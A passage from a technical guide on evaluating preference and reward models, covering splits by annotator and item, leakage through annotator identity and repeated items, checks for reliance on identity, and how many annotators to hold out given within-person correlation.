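|---|---|---|
| Both | over 99% | 19.2% |
| One | under 1% in total with the row below | 49.2% |
| Neither | | 31.6% |

Later work on the same data shows roughly how large the effect is. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* tests its method on the yeast pairs with a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The method scored 0.82 on random test sets and 0.82 on pairs with two familiar proteins, but 0.62 with one familiar protein and 0.61 with none. The order of the methods can also change. *SPRINT* compared five programs and found that PIPE2 scored below two of the others on random test pairs but above both on pairs with unfamiliar proteins. A developer who picks a reward model by its score on a random split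 could likewise pick the wrong one for new users.

Park and Marcotte recommend a separate score for each class. When a pair contains two different kinds of thing, such as a protein and a drug, they recommend four scores, because either member may be the familiar one. An annotator and an item are such a pair. Park and Marcotte accept that a random test set may be fine for someone who cares only about familiar pairs, provided the report mentions the limitation.

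A developer who has a separate score for each cell can extend the earlier formula for a mix of known and new people to products that also reuse some items. The developer weights each cell's score by how often that case will arise. A single score from a random split doesn't contain enough information for this.

### Choosing settings on a third group of people

A split by annotator needs a third group of people, separate from the training and test annotators, for choosing the model's settings. Developers usually train a model many times with different settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and keep the version that does best. If they compare versions on the training annotators, they may choose settings that suit only those people, because extra passes can keep improving predictions for them after predictions for new people have begun to get worse. Comparing versions on the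 test annotators will make the final score too high.

In the example, the developer can take this group from the 80 training annotators. Setting aside 20 of them and 200 of the 800 training items leaves about 1,800 labels for trial runs and about 200 labels on which both the person and the item are new. After choosing the best version, the developer retrains it with the same settings on all 3,200 training labels and tests it once on the 20 test annotators, who played no part in the choice.

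Ryan and colleagues used their validation group in this way to choose settings for SynthesizeMe and its competitors. They also used the people in PRISM's training and validation groups to improve the language model's instructions for describing a person. They then used the finished instructions unchanged on Chatbot Arena, which was a stricter check because nobody from the Arena had influenced the wording.

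*One Adapts to Any*, the Meta Reward Modeling paper, divides people into two groups rather than three. It chooses the number of training passes by "held-out evaluation on each dataset". If that evaluation included the unseen people, the final scores for those people would be slightly too high.

Holding out a third set of items does not replace holding out annotators. For Reddit TL;DR, OpenAI marked one set of posts for selecting models and another for final evaluation. This keeps the final posts out of model selection, but the same workers may have judged both sets.

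### Separating adaptation examples from scored ones

For a personalized model, each held-out annotator's labels also need to be split, with one part for adaptation and one for testing. In the example, each held-out annotator has about 40 labels on training items, which can be used for adaptation, and 10 on held-out items, which can be used for testing. Each known annotator also supplied about 40 labels on training items, so the model has about the same amount of information on each person in both groups.

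This arrangement imitates a product that shows newcomers a standard set of comparisons that others have already judged. If the product will instead learn from newcomers' own questions, the adaptation items should also be left out of training. The developer would then have to collect more labels from the test people or divide the 10 labels on held-out items between adaptation and scoring, and 10 is too few for most purposes.

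Where labels have dates, the adaptation examples should come first. Ryan and colleagues put each person's conversations in order of time and divided them into three parts:

- the first 50%, from which the method learns about the person;
- the next 20%, on which the method checks what it has learned;
- the last 30%, which count toward the score.

SynthesizeMe needs the middle part to select among a language model's guesses about why a person made their choices. It keeps the guesses that best predict the choices in that part. It therefore uses 70% of a person's labels before scoring starts, and a claim about how many examples it needs should count all of those labels. The median Arena user in the benchmark has seven comparisons, which leaves about two to score.

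Comparisons from the same conversation should be on the same side of the split. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to an opening prompt, and four ratings give six pairs. If a model has learned during adaptation that someone rated A above B and B above C, it can infer that the person rated A above C, so predicting that pair correctly would not show that it understands the person's taste.

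### A control of equal size

Suppose a model trained on 4,000 labels from the developer's usual random split scores four points higher than a model trained on 3,200 labels from the double split. Part of the difference may come from the 800 extra labels. A control model can rule this out.

The 100 annotators gave about 4,000 labels on the 800 training items. The developer draws 3,200 of these at random, trains the control on them, and tests both models on the 200 labels of the double split. Both models have trained on the same amount of data, and the test items are new to both, but only the control has trained on other choices by the test people. Both models are tested on the same people, so it doesn't matter whether those people are unusually easy to predict.

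The control has about 32 labels from each of 100 people, whereas the original model has 40 from each of 80. This difference may matter for a personalized model. The developer can avoid it by replacing 20 of the 80 training annotators with the 20 test annotators, which gives 80 people with 40 labels each. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, also samples whole annotators. It adds all of one annotator's comparisons at a time until the training set is large enough, because drawing single comparisons could leave some annotators with only one.

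The pooled baseline for a personalized model needs similar care. Ryan and colleagues trained theirs on everything, including the test people's earlier choices, except the comparisons they would score. This imitates a company that regularly retrains on all its customers' feedback, and it gives the pooled model access to the same choices as the personalized models. To measure how well a pooled model serves someone it has never trained on, the developer has to train a second version without any of the test people's choices.

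### Which public datasets allow a split by annotator

| Dataset | Annotator code | People | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | 1,396 | about 49 rated responses |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | 13,383 | about 2.5 comparisons |
| Reddit TL;DR | Yes | 40 with at least 50 labels | about 3,750 comparisons |
| MultiPref | Yes | 227 | about 184 comparisons |
| Anthropic HH | No | Unknown | Unknown |

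Chatbot Arena has by far the most people, so a developer can hold out thousands of them to test a pooled model. It is much less useful for personalized models, because only 1,004 users made five or more comparisons. Reddit TL;DR has enough labels from each worker to model individual preferences in detail, but a test group of 20 is a small sample for measuring generalization to new people.

MultiPref is closest to the worked example. According to *ResponseRank*, it has 10,461 pairs of responses with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Because several people judged each pair, all four cells of the grid contain data. Holding out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the items would leave about 26,800 labels for training and 1,700 for the double split, if the work was spread evenly. The developer should balance experts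 and crowdworkers across the groups. *ResponseRank* uses a random test set of 2,000 comparisons, which suits comparing training methods but puts the same annotators in both the training and test sets.

PRISM lies between these extremes and is still used. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses it to test how well a system adapts to changes in people's preferences.

### What a split of PRISM can show

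Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants included samples of 300 people each from the United States and Britain, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI system, and was then asked to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial.

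In each conversation, participants wrote a prompt and rated up to four responses from different models by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Participants then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, which gave two responses at each further turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses from 21 models. To turn ratings into preference pairs, Ryan and colleagues compared all the responses within a turn and dropped pairs whose scores were less than 10% apart.

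Since PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, the cell for new annotators on training items is almost empty, and nearly everything a held-out person rated falls into the double split. If a developer holds out a fifth of the people and a fifth of everyone else's conversations, the training set keeps 64% of the data, as in the worked example, but the double split gets 20% instead of 4%.

However, the annotator gap becomes harder to interpret. A participant who asked about elections in four conversations may well ask about them again in the fifth, so a model trained on the first four has an advantage even if it has learned nothing about that person's taste. A new participant may raise a subject that nobody in training mentioned.

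Kirk and colleagues found that topics vary somewhat with people's backgrounds. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked similar things. Of the small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be. Differences in background alone are therefore unlikely to produce a large gap, but individual people's favorite topics might.

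Two further tests can help separate taste from subject. The developer can hold out whole subjects as well as people. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, and if the developer leaves a few of those out of training, the model is tested on unfamiliar subjects for known and new participants alike. The developer can also compare people who asked nearly the same question. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. Across such clusters, people's preferences still differed even though the prompt was the same. These clusters are small, and their participants saw responses from different models, so the clusters can support a result but can't establish one alone.

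It is best to compare groups of annotators on opening turns only. Responses in later turns come from a single model and tend to be similar, so a group that held longer conversations would have harder pairs on average.

A pooled model, trained on everyone's data, may learn something about people from their questions. Kirk and colleagues suggest in *PRISM-X* that preferences partly follow the prompts people choose, which lets such a model adjust to different kinds of people without knowing who is asking. This is fair in the test, because a deployed assistant also sees its users' questions.

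Holding out PRISM participants therefore tests how well a model generalizes to new people who bring their own questions, as users of a public assistant do. If accuracy drops, this split alone can't show that differences in taste are the cause. To show that, a developer needs items that several people judged, as in MultiPref. The results also apply most directly to English-speaking crowdworkers discussing contentious subjects, because two thirds of the requested conversations were about values or controversies.

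## How identity and repeated items leak into the score

Leakage happens when a model can use information during a test that it will not have in deployment, which makes its score too high. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found errors in 329 papers, including leakage in every field.

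Preference data can leak in two ways. A model may identify who made a choice, which raises its score on an item split because the test annotators also appear in training. It may also memorize what other people chose on the same item, which raises its score on an annotator split. A double split, which holds out both annotators and items, prevents both leaks as long as the developer has merged duplicate accounts and duplicate prompts.

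### Identifiers and learned codes

The simplest way to give a model an annotator's identity is to write it in the input. Orlikowski and colleagues put a line such as "Annotator: unique identifier 72" above each text, and the model learned how annotator 72 tends to rate.

Other models turn the identifier into a list of numbers that they adjust during training. The personalized language model that Kirk and colleagues built for *PRISM-X* gives participant i the code

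$$e_i = V w_i$$

where V is a set of components that all participants share and the weights w_i belong to one participant. Training uses each choice twice, once with the participant's own code and once with a generic code, e₀, which the model falls back on for strangers.

To measure how much a score depends on identity, a developer can score known participants' held-out choices twice, first with their personal codes and then with the generic code, e₀. The difference between the two scores is what the personal codes contribute, and none of it will carry over to a new person.

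A learned code can capture any stable habit, including habits unrelated to response quality. If the data preserve the order in which annotators saw the two responses, the code may record that annotator 72 clicks the left one when unsure. Other fields can identify people by accident. In a small team, a batch number or browser language may belong to only one person, so deleting the annotator column doesn't hide who that person is if the model still receives those fields.

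### When annotators write the text

Even deleting every such field may not be enough if the annotators wrote the prompts, because people have recognizable vocabularies and favorite subjects. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Half the prompts had fewer than 100 characters. After training on 16 prompts per person, the main program correctly identified the author of a new prompt 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

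Word choice identified people more reliably than meaning or style did. A program that counted only words and word pairs scored 63%, one using a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 52%, and one using ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, scored 25%. When Patel and colleagues rewrote every prompt with a paraphrasing model, the main program's score fell to 43%.

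Ordinary questions probably identify their authors less well than this. None of the four filters in *PromptPrint* removes near-identical prompts, so someone who pastes the same template every day is easy to spot. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, removed most such repetition from a larger version of WildChat. Their task was also harder, because the program had to decide whether the author was a known user at all. It correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known users, at a setting where it also wrongly matched 10% of strangers to known users. For about 30 users of AI coding agents, it did so for 50% to 75%.

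The program in *PromptPrint* was also poor at telling known users from strangers, with an error rate of 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well only when the author was certain to be one of the known users. An item split gives a reward model the same advantage, since every test annotator appears in the training data.

Recognizing an author raises a reward model's accuracy only if the model also connects that person's writing style with their taste, which neither study tested. This could happen in PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's comparisons, where the people who judged the responses also wrote the prompts. In Reddit TL;DR, workers judged summaries of other people's posts, so the text contains none of their writing, but the way posts were assigned could still identify them. For example, if one worker judged all the posts about relationships, the model could identify that worker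 from the subject.

Responses can also reveal a simulated user's identity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* warns against generating a separate set of responses to suit each simulated user, because a model could then predict choices by detecting which user each response was meant for, without learning anyone's preferences. The researchers avoided this by having all 60 simulated users judge the same 20 responses to each prompt.

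### The 2019 experiments on question writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed early on how much a writer's identity can affect a test. They studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the material and also determined the right answers:

- For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.
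- For OpenBookQA, a worker turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question with several wrong answers.
- For CommonsenseQA, a worker wrote a question connecting two everyday concepts.

A question writer's habits can reveal the correct answer. If one writer usually makes the correct option the longest, a model that learns this will do well on that writer's other questions and badly on everyone else's. The risk is greater when a few people write most of the questions, as they did for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

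| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without annotator ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| p-value of the gain | 0.018 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| Change on groups of unseen writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Geva and colleagues first added each writer's ID to the input of BERT, a language model from 2018. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

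They then removed the IDs and trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive writers and a sixth option for everyone else. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for MNLI writers.

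In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on held-out writers, either one prolific writer at a time or groups of five people who had each written little. They compared each result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups, though the size of each drop is uncertain because some groups had only about 50 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups and rose for the rest. Results for single prolific writers were also mixed, ranging from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 8.2 on OpenBookQA.

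A low score on an unseen writer could just mean that the writer asks hard questions. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of each prolific writer's examples from the test set into training, removing an equal number of other training examples to keep the set the same size. These few examples should help a lot if the model needs to learn the writer's habits, but only a little if the questions are hard for everyone. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers.

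The same procedure changed little on MNLI, and Geva and colleagues concluded that the differences between MNLI writers came mostly from how difficult their examples were. They suggested that the model was robust because the dataset was larger and the work was spread more evenly among writers. Yet giving the model the writer's ID had raised its MNLI score by 1.6 points, the most statistically secure of the three gains. A writer's identity can thus carry a little useful information even when the text barely reveals it and training on that writer's examples hardly helps.

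The paper recommends using separate annotators for training and testing. That advice also applies to preference data, but the 23-point drop does not. The question writers controlled both the text and its answer, so the model could learn to link the two. An annotator who only judges responses written by a language model affects the choice but not the text. A model therefore can't learn that person's habits from the text and needs an identifier, a profile or earlier choices.

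### Profiles that single out one person

A demographic profile can identify an annotator if nobody else shares it, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that profiles helped mainly with annotators who had unique ones. Unique profiles are common in small teams. Six age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 240 combinations. If 100 annotators were spread evenly across them, about 66 would have a unique profile. Real annotators cluster in the common combinations, so the number would be lower, but each extra attribute raises it.

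A model can score almost as well with a similar person's profile as with the user's own. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a model to sort news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. In one experiment, they instead gave each user the history of a similar person and kept that pairing throughout training and testing. Accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with users' own histories. When they then gave the model trained on borrowed histories the users' real ones, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned to use the borrowed history as an identifier for the user, or it may have learned from the kind of articles in it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

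Holding out annotators prevents the model from using a profile to identify someone whose preferences were in the training data. If profiles still improve predictions for held-out annotators, the model has learned something that applies to other people with similar profiles.

### The same item with other people's labels

An annotator split leaves a different way to score well without understanding the responses. Take 100 annotators, hold out 20, and suppose five randomly chosen people labeled each item. A test label comes from one of the 20. Its item is missing from training only if the other four labels also come from held-out people, who now number 19 of the remaining 99:

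$$\frac{19\cdot 18\cdot 17\cdot 16}{99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96}\approx 0.001$$

So 99.9% of the test labels are for items that also appear in the training set, with labels from an average of 3.2 other people. This share falls only when items have very few labels.

| Labels per item | Test labels whose item appears in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

With one label per item, an annotator split is already a double split.

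Memorized labels can raise the score a lot. In the earlier example where every item divides people 83 to 17, a program that repeats the majority label from three other people, without using the item's text, predicts a new person's choice 78% of the time. The maximum possible is 83%. When people are unanimous on 44% of the items and evenly split on the rest, the same program reaches the maximum of 72%.

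Reward models memorize items. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI trained on its comparisons for only one pass, because further passes quickly worsened predictions on other data. Even in a single pass, the model overfits if the pairs from one ranking are scattered through the training data, because they share a prompt, as Lambert's textbook explains. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

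Memorization also distorts comparisons between models. *Reward Basis Decomposition* notes that a model trained on one pair from a prompt can recall which response won when that response appears again in another pair. An off-the-shelf model cannot do this, so the comparison overstates how much the trained model gained from the annotators' preferences.

Some researchers deliberately put the same items and people in both the training and test sets. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well? (2026)* places at least one label for every text and from every annotator in the training set, because the algorithms it compares need both. The resulting scores measure how well a model fills gaps in an existing table of labels, which is useful to a company that wants to predict how its annotators would have labeled items they skipped. The scores don't measure how well the model will do with new people or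 texts.

An item can also recur under a different number. Two visitors to Chatbot Arena may type the same popular riddle, and a split by item number could put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan list duplicates as a separate type of leakage. A developer can look for duplicates by comparing the texts, then repeat the test without the closest matches. Romanova and colleagues checked whether articles to be classified also appeared in the user's own history. They found one exact match among 1,605, and removing the most similar 9.7% of cases barely changed their main comparison.

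### When using identity is legitimate

Identity counts as leakage if the model will not have the same information in deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns a setting with the same dependence. For example, one study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had data from the same patients in training and test. Kapoor and Narayanan also criticize a model that predicted high blood pressure from patients' use of drugs that treat it, because the model would not have that information about a new patient.

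Suppose a reward model scores 70% on new items without codes identifying the annotators, 75% with them, and 69% on new people. If a publisher uses the model in a tool for the twelve editors who labeled the data, 75% is the right figure, and the five points gained from the codes are personalization. For a public assistant, the right figure is 69%, and those five points are leakage.

The same reasoning applies to the other routes. A person's country or age group is fair to use if the product will ask for it. Cues in a prompt are also fair to use, since the product's users will write prompts too, but any advantage from recognizing a particular training annotator won't carry over to new people. Using other people's labels on the same reply is fair for a help desk that reuses prewritten replies, but it makes the score misleading for an assistant that writes new ones.

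The information must also be available when the prediction is made. If a language model writes a description of an editor from all of the editor's choices, including those in the test, the description leaks the answers even though the editor is a known user. The description should draw only on choices made before the one being predicted.

A model that memorizes people may not have learned what makes a response good. Its predictions will still be more accurate in use if the information it memorized applies there, but higher accuracy doesn't mean the scores can be used to improve responses. For example, a model that has learned that an editor clicks the left-hand response will predict the editor's clicks better, but it won't give the editor better drafts. Showing the editor the same pairs in both orders would reveal this habit.

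### Checking whether a model relies on identity

A developer can start by testing whether the input predicts the annotator, as Geva and colleagues did. This means training a classifier on the prompts and responses, then testing it on new items from the same people. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the annotator with the most items, which may be far above one in a hundred. If the classifier does no better, the text probably doesn't identify people. If it does much better, the reward model could be using the same cues, and the annotator gap will help show whether they matter. Repeating the test with only the prompts and then only the responses shows where the cues are.

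If a model receives identifiers, the next check is to shuffle them and measure how far accuracy falls, which the developer has to do after training. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, explain that a model trained on shuffled identifiers learns the new assignment, since each person still has their own code. They swapped identifiers only between people with similar amounts of activity, so that a difference in the amount of data would not be mistaken for a difference in taste.

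If shuffling the identifiers makes no difference, the model is not using them to any effect. A fall in accuracy shows that the model depends on them, but not that they help. Zheng and colleagues studied video recommenders that learn how heavily to weigh features such as tags and music for each viewer. In one recommender, giving viewers each other's weights lowered accuracy by 4.64 percentage points, but even with their own weights it was 0.69 points less accurate than a recommender that used the same weights for everybody. Its personal weights came from the same learned code as other parts of the model, and when the researchers gave them a separate code, the effect of swapping almost disappeared. They recommend reporting the loss from shuffling together with the gain over a model without personal weights. The loss is evidence of useful personalization only if there is also a gain.

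The equivalent comparison for a reward model is the content-only baseline. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)* shows why a high score alone proves little. Reward models scored 70% to 75% on its test of individual preferences without any information about the individuals, because what one person wants often overlaps with what most people consider a good answer.

The baseline also needs to be trained without user histories. Romanova and colleagues found that hiding users' histories from a finished model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, while a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original. The first comparison overstates the value of the histories because the original model had learned to rely on them.

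The developer can also score one person with parameters or examples from another, as *Reward Basis Decomposition* does with preference choices. It is best to choose the second person deliberately, because two random people differ in subject matter as well as taste. Romanova and colleagues tried several replacements on the same trained model:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
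| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points. Most of that drop occurred because the wrong history misled the model, since a model with no history did much better. Differences in topic were enough to produce most of the gap. When the model received only the categories of the six earlier articles, the gap between a user's own history and a random user's was still 86% as large. But the categories did not explain the benefit of having a history. With only the user's own categories, the model scored 76.7%, slightly below the model trained without histories.

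The advantage over a similar user's history also shrank for new people. It was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 for others, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2 that includes zero. A large loss with a random person's parameters but almost none with a similar person's indicates that the model has learned about topics or broad types of people. A loss that remains with a similar person suggests that it has learned something more individual, and the evidence is stronger if the loss appears among new people rather than known ones. *Less Is Personal (2026)* makes the comparison stricter by replacing one record in a user's profile with another person's record on similar content.

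To check whether repeated items affect the score, the developer can predict each held-out annotator's choice from the majority label that people in the training set gave the same item, breaking ties at random. If this lookup scores as well as the reward model, the test gives no evidence that the model does more than repeat what others chose. The model may still have learned to judge the responses from their text, so the developer should retrain it without the test items and score the same people again. If accuracy falls sharply, the original score depended on having seen the items. If accuracy stays about the same, the model can predict people's choices on items without having seen anyone's labels for them.

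## How many people to hold out and how to state the uncertainty

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on eight held-out annotators who each labeled 1,000 pairs, and the model correctly predicts 70% of the 8,000 choices. This is strong evidence about how well the model predicts those eight people's choices, but much weaker evidence about the product's users, who will differ from the annotators just as the annotators differ from one another. The developer has only eight people's results from which to estimate how large those differences are, and another 1,000 labels from each person would hardly help.

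Some tests are this small. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labelers into five groups of about eight people and held out one group at a time. Dong and colleagues compared personalized reward models on datasets with five, six and eight annotators, and only the dataset with five used real people.

### The design effect

Each label gets a score of 1 if the model predicts it correctly and 0 if not. If the accuracy is p, the variance of a single score is v = p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. The correlation between the scores of two labels from the same person is ρ, which is above zero if the model predicts some people better than others. For now, we assume that scores from different people are uncorrelated.

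A person with n labels contributes n separate variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρv. The variance of that person's total score is therefore

$$nv + n(n-1)\rho v = nv\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

Adding up G people and dividing by the squared number of labels, (Gn)², gives the variance of the measured accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{v}{Gn}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the variance the developer would get if every label came from a different person. The bracket is the design effect, a formula from survey sampling. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish.

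With 1,000 labels from each of eight people and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21. The standard error grows by the square root of that, from 0.5 points to 2.3. The 8,000 labels give about as precise an estimate as 380 labels from 380 different people, and even unlimited labels from the same eight people would be equivalent to only 400.

Even a correlation of 0.02 means that the model's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Spreading the same 8,000 labels over more people removes most of the uncertainty that this variation adds to the accuracy estimate.

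| Test annotators | Labels each | Design effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 2.35 points |
| 40 | 200 | 4.98 | 1.14 points |
| 200 | 40 | 1.78 | 0.68 points |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.14 | 0.55 points |
| 8,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 points |

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes the same problem in a study of the earnings of 18,946 Americans in 49 state groups. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but with 387 people per state, the correct standard errors for state-level effects were 3.7 times the naive ones. For groups of unequal size, the guide adds the variance of the group sizes, divided by their mean, to the n − 1 in the design effect. If the eight annotators averaged 1,000 labels with a standard deviation of 1,000, the design effect would double to 41 and the standard error would be 3.3 points.

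The right value of ρ depends on the data. Dong and colleagues report that the five Reddit TL;DR annotators each agreed with the majority between 81% and 87% of the time. For a model that always predicts the majority's choice, ρ would then be about 0.005. In another dataset, agreement among eight simulated annotators ranged from 33% to 93%, which would make ρ greater than 0.1. A developer can estimate ρ from a pilot by taking the variance in the model's accuracy across people, subtracting the variance expected from random error alone, and dividing by v.

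Recruiting people costs money too. If recruiting and briefing one person costs as much as c labels, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is to collect about

$$n^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

labels from each. With ρ = 0.02 and c = 10, that is 22 labels per person. Personalized models may need more, because some of each person's labels go to adaptation.

### Why eight people are too few for the usual interval

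The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 65.4% to 74.6%. But the developer doesn't know ρ and has to estimate the standard error from the same eight people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard method for benchmark questions that come in groups. Applied to annotators, the method subtracts the overall accuracy from each score and adds up the results for each person. It then squares those sums, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by the total number of labels.

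With eight equally productive annotators, this method understates the variance by an eighth on average. The multiplier should also be 2.36 instead of 1.96, to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. If people's accuracies are normally distributed, an interval without either correction contains the true accuracy about 89% of the time instead of 95%. With both corrections, the margin in the example is about 5.5 points.

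Cameron and Miller write that "few" groups can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. For tests that should have a 5% false positive rate, *GYROval* puts the actual rate at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups.

A statistical model of how people differ can give more accurate intervals than resampling the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several methods, including resampling, on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group gave intervals with the right coverage in small samples. However, the researchers generated the data from the model's own assumptions, which included very large differences between groups. Those assumptions make a ρ as low as 0.02 practically impossible, so a developer who borrows the method for annotators should allow for smaller differences. No formula can make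 up for people the developer never tested, so it is safer to hold out at least 50.

The number also depends on how small an annotator gap the developer wants to detect. With 50 labels per person and ρ = 0.02, a test needs about 80 known and 80 new annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of four points.

### Barreto and colleagues' bound

Barreto and colleagues prove a related result for a model's loss. Take m people drawn at random from the target population and n labels from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, their Proposition 1 limits the difference between the average loss on these labels, L_S, and the average loss over the whole population, L_D:

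$$\big|L_S-L_D\big| \;\le\; \frac{g}{3m}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{g}{3m}\right)^2+\frac{2g}{m}\left(B+\frac{W}{n}\right)}\,, \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here W and B abbreviate two variances from the paper:

- W is the within-person variance: how much the loss varies from one label to the next for the same person, averaged over people. More labels per person reduce its effect, because the formula divides it by n.
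- B is the between-person variance: how much people's average losses differ. Only more people reduce its effect.
- δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. At δ = 0.05, g is 3.69.

Suppose the developer can afford 40,000 labels, W is 0.04 and B is 0.01.

| People | Labels each | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.010 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

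For 40 people with 1,000 labels each, W/n is 0.00004 and B is 0.01, so nearly all the variance comes from differences between people. Unlimited labels from those 40 people would lower the limit by less than 0.0001. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one label per person makes the best use of a fixed budget, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

The bound and the design effect are both based on the variance of the average loss, (W/n + B)/m, which is the earlier formula with ρ = B/(W + B). For large m, the bound is about 2.7 standard errors. With only 40 people, nearly half of the bound comes from the two terms in g/(3m), which allow for the chance that a small sample misses a few people with extreme losses.

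Barreto and colleagues cap the loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so 0.084 does not mean 8.4 percentage points of accuracy. The limit measures only how closely the sample matches the population, so the loss itself could still be high. It also applies only if the people come from the population the product will serve, and 40 contractors usually do not.

The proposition also requires a single classifier fixed in advance. A model fitted to the same labels does not meet this condition, because it was selected for its low loss on them. For that case, a second proposition replaces g with a larger quantity that grows with the number of meaningfully different classifiers that training could have produced. A finished model tested on held-out people meets the condition, provided nobody used the results on those people to select it.

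Each person in this setup gets a separate random draw of items. If many annotators judge the same items, their scores are not independent, because a hard pair lowers accuracy for all of them. The test then needs enough items as well as enough people.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Recent research on this trade-off mostly concerns how many responses to collect per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated human ratings and two models, one that matched the human ratings and one that was slightly distorted. They checked whether a statistical test could tell the models apart. Five to ten responses per item were often too few, and when the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer per item.

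Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical ratings. For each of their datasets, 1,000 responses or fewer were enough to distinguish the models on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten responses per item. The best balance between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for testing agreement with the majority vote, and more raters per item for testing how well a model captures the range of opinion.

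These recommendations don't determine how many people to hold out, because 500 items with ten responses each could come from ten people or 5,000. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they treated a person's responses to different items as independent, which in effect sets ρ to zero.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters all judged for safety. One procedure drew new raters for each conversation, and the other drew raters once and kept their responses to every conversation. With 5,000 responses and a model whose responses were 30% random, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 under the first procedure and 0.045 under the second. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models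 were equally good, so the first procedure, which ignored who the raters were, overstated the evidence.

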